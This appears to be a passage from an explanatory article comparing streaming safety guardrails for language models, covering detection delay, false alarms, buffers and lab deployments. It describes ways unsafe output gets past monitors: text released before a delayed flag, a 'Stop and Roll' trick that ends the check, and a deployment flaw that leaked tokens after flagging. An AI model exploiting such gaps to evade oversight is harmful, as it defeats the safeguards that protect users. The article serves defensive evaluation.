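A guardrail trained on complete answers does badly on fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested a classifier built on a seven-billion-parameter model. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole and about 37% when it checked them token by token. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the classifier's training on complete answers. Running the classifier at every token probably also contributes, because it creates hundreds of chances for a mistake.

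Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label on every token. To make the labels, a language model picked out the harmful sentences, and software marked all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. This method is crude because a harmful sentence can contain innocent nouns, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses nuances. During training, a second component judges the whole response, and the monitor is penalised for contradicting it.

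The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens. As Li and colleagues raised that number, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for a children's product and a higher one for customer service.

All three sizes of the monitor scored above 95 on macro F1, a 100-point measure that falls when a detector misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. The largest flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers. But the test answers came from the same dataset as the training examples, so these results may overstate how well the monitor would work on other answers.

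On average, the monitor caught a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so the user would already have very roughly 75 words if the application sent text as it was generated. The 18% is measured from the start of the answer, so we can't tell from it how many of those words were harmful.

The Qwen Team at Alibaba put more work into finding where the unsafe content begins. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it took unsafe answers, cut them off at each token, and had several language models continue from there. It marked the unsafe content as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far unsafe by itself. Without that second check, the team might have labeled a harmless opening unsafe because of what a model happened to write next.

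The resulting guardrail, Qwen3Guard-Stream, gives a verdict on every token and flags an answer after two bad verdicts in a row. The team tested it on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flag fell within that sentence. Responses that included a model's reasoning were harder, because reasoning is long and loosely structured. In about 67% of those, the guardrail detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens.

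The team also combined the guardrail with a 40-token buffer. When the guardrail flags something, the application rolls the answer back and makes the model try again, up to five times, so the user may get a safe answer instead of part of an unsafe one. With a small Qwen model, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average delay of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Most of the test prompts were attempts to get harmful answers, so ordinary users would probably wait less.

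### Forecasts and checked sentences

A guardrail can estimate whether an answer is likely to become unsafe, instead of checking whether it already is. For example, an answer that begins "The quietest way into your neighbour's house is" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence would. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train a guardrail called StreamGuard in *Predict, Don't React*. Four language models each wrote four continuations from each chosen point in an answer. An existing guardrail scored all 16, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score.

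Of the Qwen Team's 813 responses, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so without a buffer the user could still receive most of that sentence. In 91% of the responses, the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the answer, so the results show little about how well either model detects harm that appears deep in a long answer.

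These 813 responses are all unsafe, so a guardrail could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Kavumba and colleagues therefore also tested StreamGuard on harmless answers that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and it flagged 4.5% of them. When they trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it was on time more often (95.1%), but false alarms rose to 6.8%.

Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, a guardrail that checks text before it is released. The server splits the answer at punctuation marks into chunks of about ten tokens and holds each chunk until SentGuard passes it. The model writes the next chunk while SentGuard checks the current one.

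This overlap saves most of the waiting. An average answer in their tests had 16 chunks, so pausing the model for a 36-millisecond check on each one would add 576 milliseconds. With the overlap, only the last check adds to the total, as long as the model takes longer to write a chunk than the guardrail takes to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes chunks faster than the guardrail can check them, and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues estimated these figures by replaying stored answers. The user also has to wait for the first chunk, which takes 0.2 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second.

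SentGuard was trained on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, which would mean interrupting about one harmless answer in 14. On one set, it wrongly flagged 15.2%. The buffer also can't help when a sentence looks harmless until the next one changes its meaning, because by then the first sentence is on the screen.

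### The comparison in November 2026

A separate guardrail model needs its own computing power, which is a particular problem when one laptop or phone has to run both models. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) proposes a less demanding design called ToRA, which adds the guardrail to the model that writes the answer. At each token, the upper half of the model runs twice, once to choose the next token and once, with small adjustments, to judge safety. When the model serves a single user, the slow part is fetching its weights from memory. The two runs share those weights, so the second adds little time.

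Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream and with SingProbe, a small classifier that uses the internal state of the model generating the answer. They used the same 813 responses and set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5%, then 1%, of a collection of safe answers. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the unsafe content and the flag.

| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
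|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers caught, 5% setting | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median detection delay, 5% setting | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Unsafe answers caught, 1% setting | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Median detection delay, 1% setting | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Time added per token | 3.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

(ToRA's figures are averages over three training runs, which is how a median can come to 8.3 tokens.)

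ToRA catches almost as much as the separate guardrail, flags it sooner, and hardly slows the model down. But all three detectors miss many more unsafe answers when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. At the 1% setting, ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream each miss about 40% of the unsafe answers. On a different collection of safe answers, the "5%" setting also produced false alarms more often than intended, in 8.3% of cases for ToRA and 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

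A detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. Kavumba and colleagues ran the same small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream at its published setting instead of holding false alarms to 5%, so it caught 90.4% of these responses, including those it flagged late.

ToRA flags unsafe content quickly in large part because Qwen3Guard-Stream marked where such content began in ToRA's training data. In a single trial without those marks, ToRA caught about as many unsafe answers (85.0%), but its median delay rose to 25 tokens.

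These tests used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, replayed existing answers, and measured speed on one type of graphics card with a single user. ToRA's speed advantage may shrink on a busy server, which has less idle computing capacity. But the design does remove one of the causes Evron suggested for late retractions, an overloaded guardrail, because it produces each verdict in the same step as the token. The delay in the table remains, and a faster chip won't shorten it, because the detector needs more text before it can detect a problem.

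### Turning the delay into a buffer

A developer can calculate the delay a buffer adds by dividing the number of tokens held back by the model's speed. Holding back 7 tokens at 50 tokens a second adds 0.14 seconds. Every token arrives that much later, but the delay doesn't accumulate, so an answer that took 18 seconds now takes 18.14. Even holding back 17 tokens, as at the 1% setting, would add only 0.34 seconds.

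That looks like a bargain, but a buffer set at the median covers only about half of the cases the guardrail catches. Take 1,000 unsafe answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream at the 5% setting:

- It catches 847. In about 424 of these, the flag comes within seven tokens, while the buffer still holds all the unsafe text.
- In the other 423 or so, some of the unsafe text has left the buffer before the flag comes.
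- It never flags the remaining 153, so the user gets them in full, 0.14 seconds late.

The buffer thus fully protects users from about 42% of the unsafe answers. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the test data mark the first unsafe sentence, not the exact token where the unsafe content starts. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a sentence usually begins with neutral words, which are harmless to release.

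A longer buffer would cover more of the late flags. A 40-token buffer would delay the text by 0.8 seconds, which many users would accept. But a developer can't work out from a median how many tokens it would take to cover, say, 95% of the answers caught, and that number could be much larger. To find it, the developer would have to measure the delays on the product's own traffic. A buffer doesn't help with answers that the guardrail never flags.

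Short secrets are harder to protect. Without a buffer, a four-token password is released before a detector with a seven-token delay can react. A buffer may hold the whole answer, but the password still gets out if the application simply releases whatever is left when the model finishes. The application should first run a last check on the complete answer, which takes little compute when the answer is short.

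Even a guardrail like Qwen3Guard, whose policy covers passwords and financial details, can't determine from a salary figure whether a particular employee is allowed to know it.

### What the laboratories run

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a system that can stop an answer mid-stream. The system is designed mainly to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt. Another estimates, at every token, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream when the estimate crosses a threshold.

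An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a real product. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the prototype, and one of them seemed to have found a method that worked on all the forbidden questions. The researchers traced this to a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (about 85 words, or 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped, because this one had already flagged the answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack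 the deployment as well as the classifier, which is close to Evron's argument about auditing the whole system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system, which works in two stages. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't get a whole answer flagged. The averaging presumably makes the probe slower to react, as the two-token rule does for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

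According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call that month a shadow deployment, which normally means running a system on real traffic without acting on its decisions. They give 0.05% as the share of all queries, not just harmless ones.

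Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older type of system refused 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. One refusal in 2,000 queries is far below the 5% and 1% settings in the ToRA comparison. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's classifiers detect a few rare and very dangerous subjects, while the research guardrails also cover subjects such as insults and copyright.

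Anthropic's post doesn't mention whether the stream pauses while the second classifier works. If the stream doesn't pause, the user keeps receiving text during exchanges that the probe has flagged as suspicious.

Less is known about how OpenAI checks text. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip design that also surveys how the laboratories screen traffic, OpenAI has a model called Safety Reasoner that reasons about whether content breaks a policy. Smaller classifiers select the content it checks. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously to avoid slowing the product down, so text can reach the user before the check is finished, much as it can with Azure's asynchronous filter.

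### Finishing the check after Stop

Two further defences don't depend on a better detector. The first deals with Stop and Roll, in which pressing Stop seems to end the check along with the answer. The server could treat Stop as an order to stop writing and nothing more:

1. The user presses Stop, and the browser tells the server.
2. The server stops the model but keeps the text written so far.
3. The guardrail checks that text in a separate job, which carries on even if the user closes the page.
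4. If the guardrail flags the text, the server records the violation, removes the answer from the saved conversation, and tells the page to erase it if the page is still open.

Evron doesn't propose this fix, but it follows from his explanation of the attack. It should require little extra work, because the server would have checked the text anyway. But half an answer may be harder to check than a whole one.

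A product with a buffer also needs a rule for what to do with the text it is holding when the user presses Stop. The safest rule is to discard that text. If the application released it to end the answer neatly, users could see unchecked text by pressing Stop.

### Keeping the data from the model

The second defence is to withhold data from the model when the user isn't allowed to see it. If an employee asks about a colleague's salary, the application checks the employee's permissions before it searches for documents, so the model never receives the personnel file. The answer can't reveal the salary, no matter how the employee times the request, because the model doesn't have it. This also protects the short secrets that a guardrail is worst at catching.

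Evron recommends a broader version, need-to-know access control, which Knostic sells. Copilot already uses the basic version, so the case for it doesn't depend on Knostic's claims.

Knostic's version is meant to cover cases that file permissions miss. A company may have shared a salary file with too many people, or the model may work out a secret from several documents that are harmless individually. Withholding files can't fully prevent the second problem unless someone knows in advance which combinations of documents reveal a secret. If the control inspects the answer instead, it is another output guardrail, and the application has to hold the text back until the check is finished.

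Access controls also wouldn't have prevented Knostic's demonstrations, because they didn't involve company files, and ordinary permissions wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, because it stole the victim's own email.
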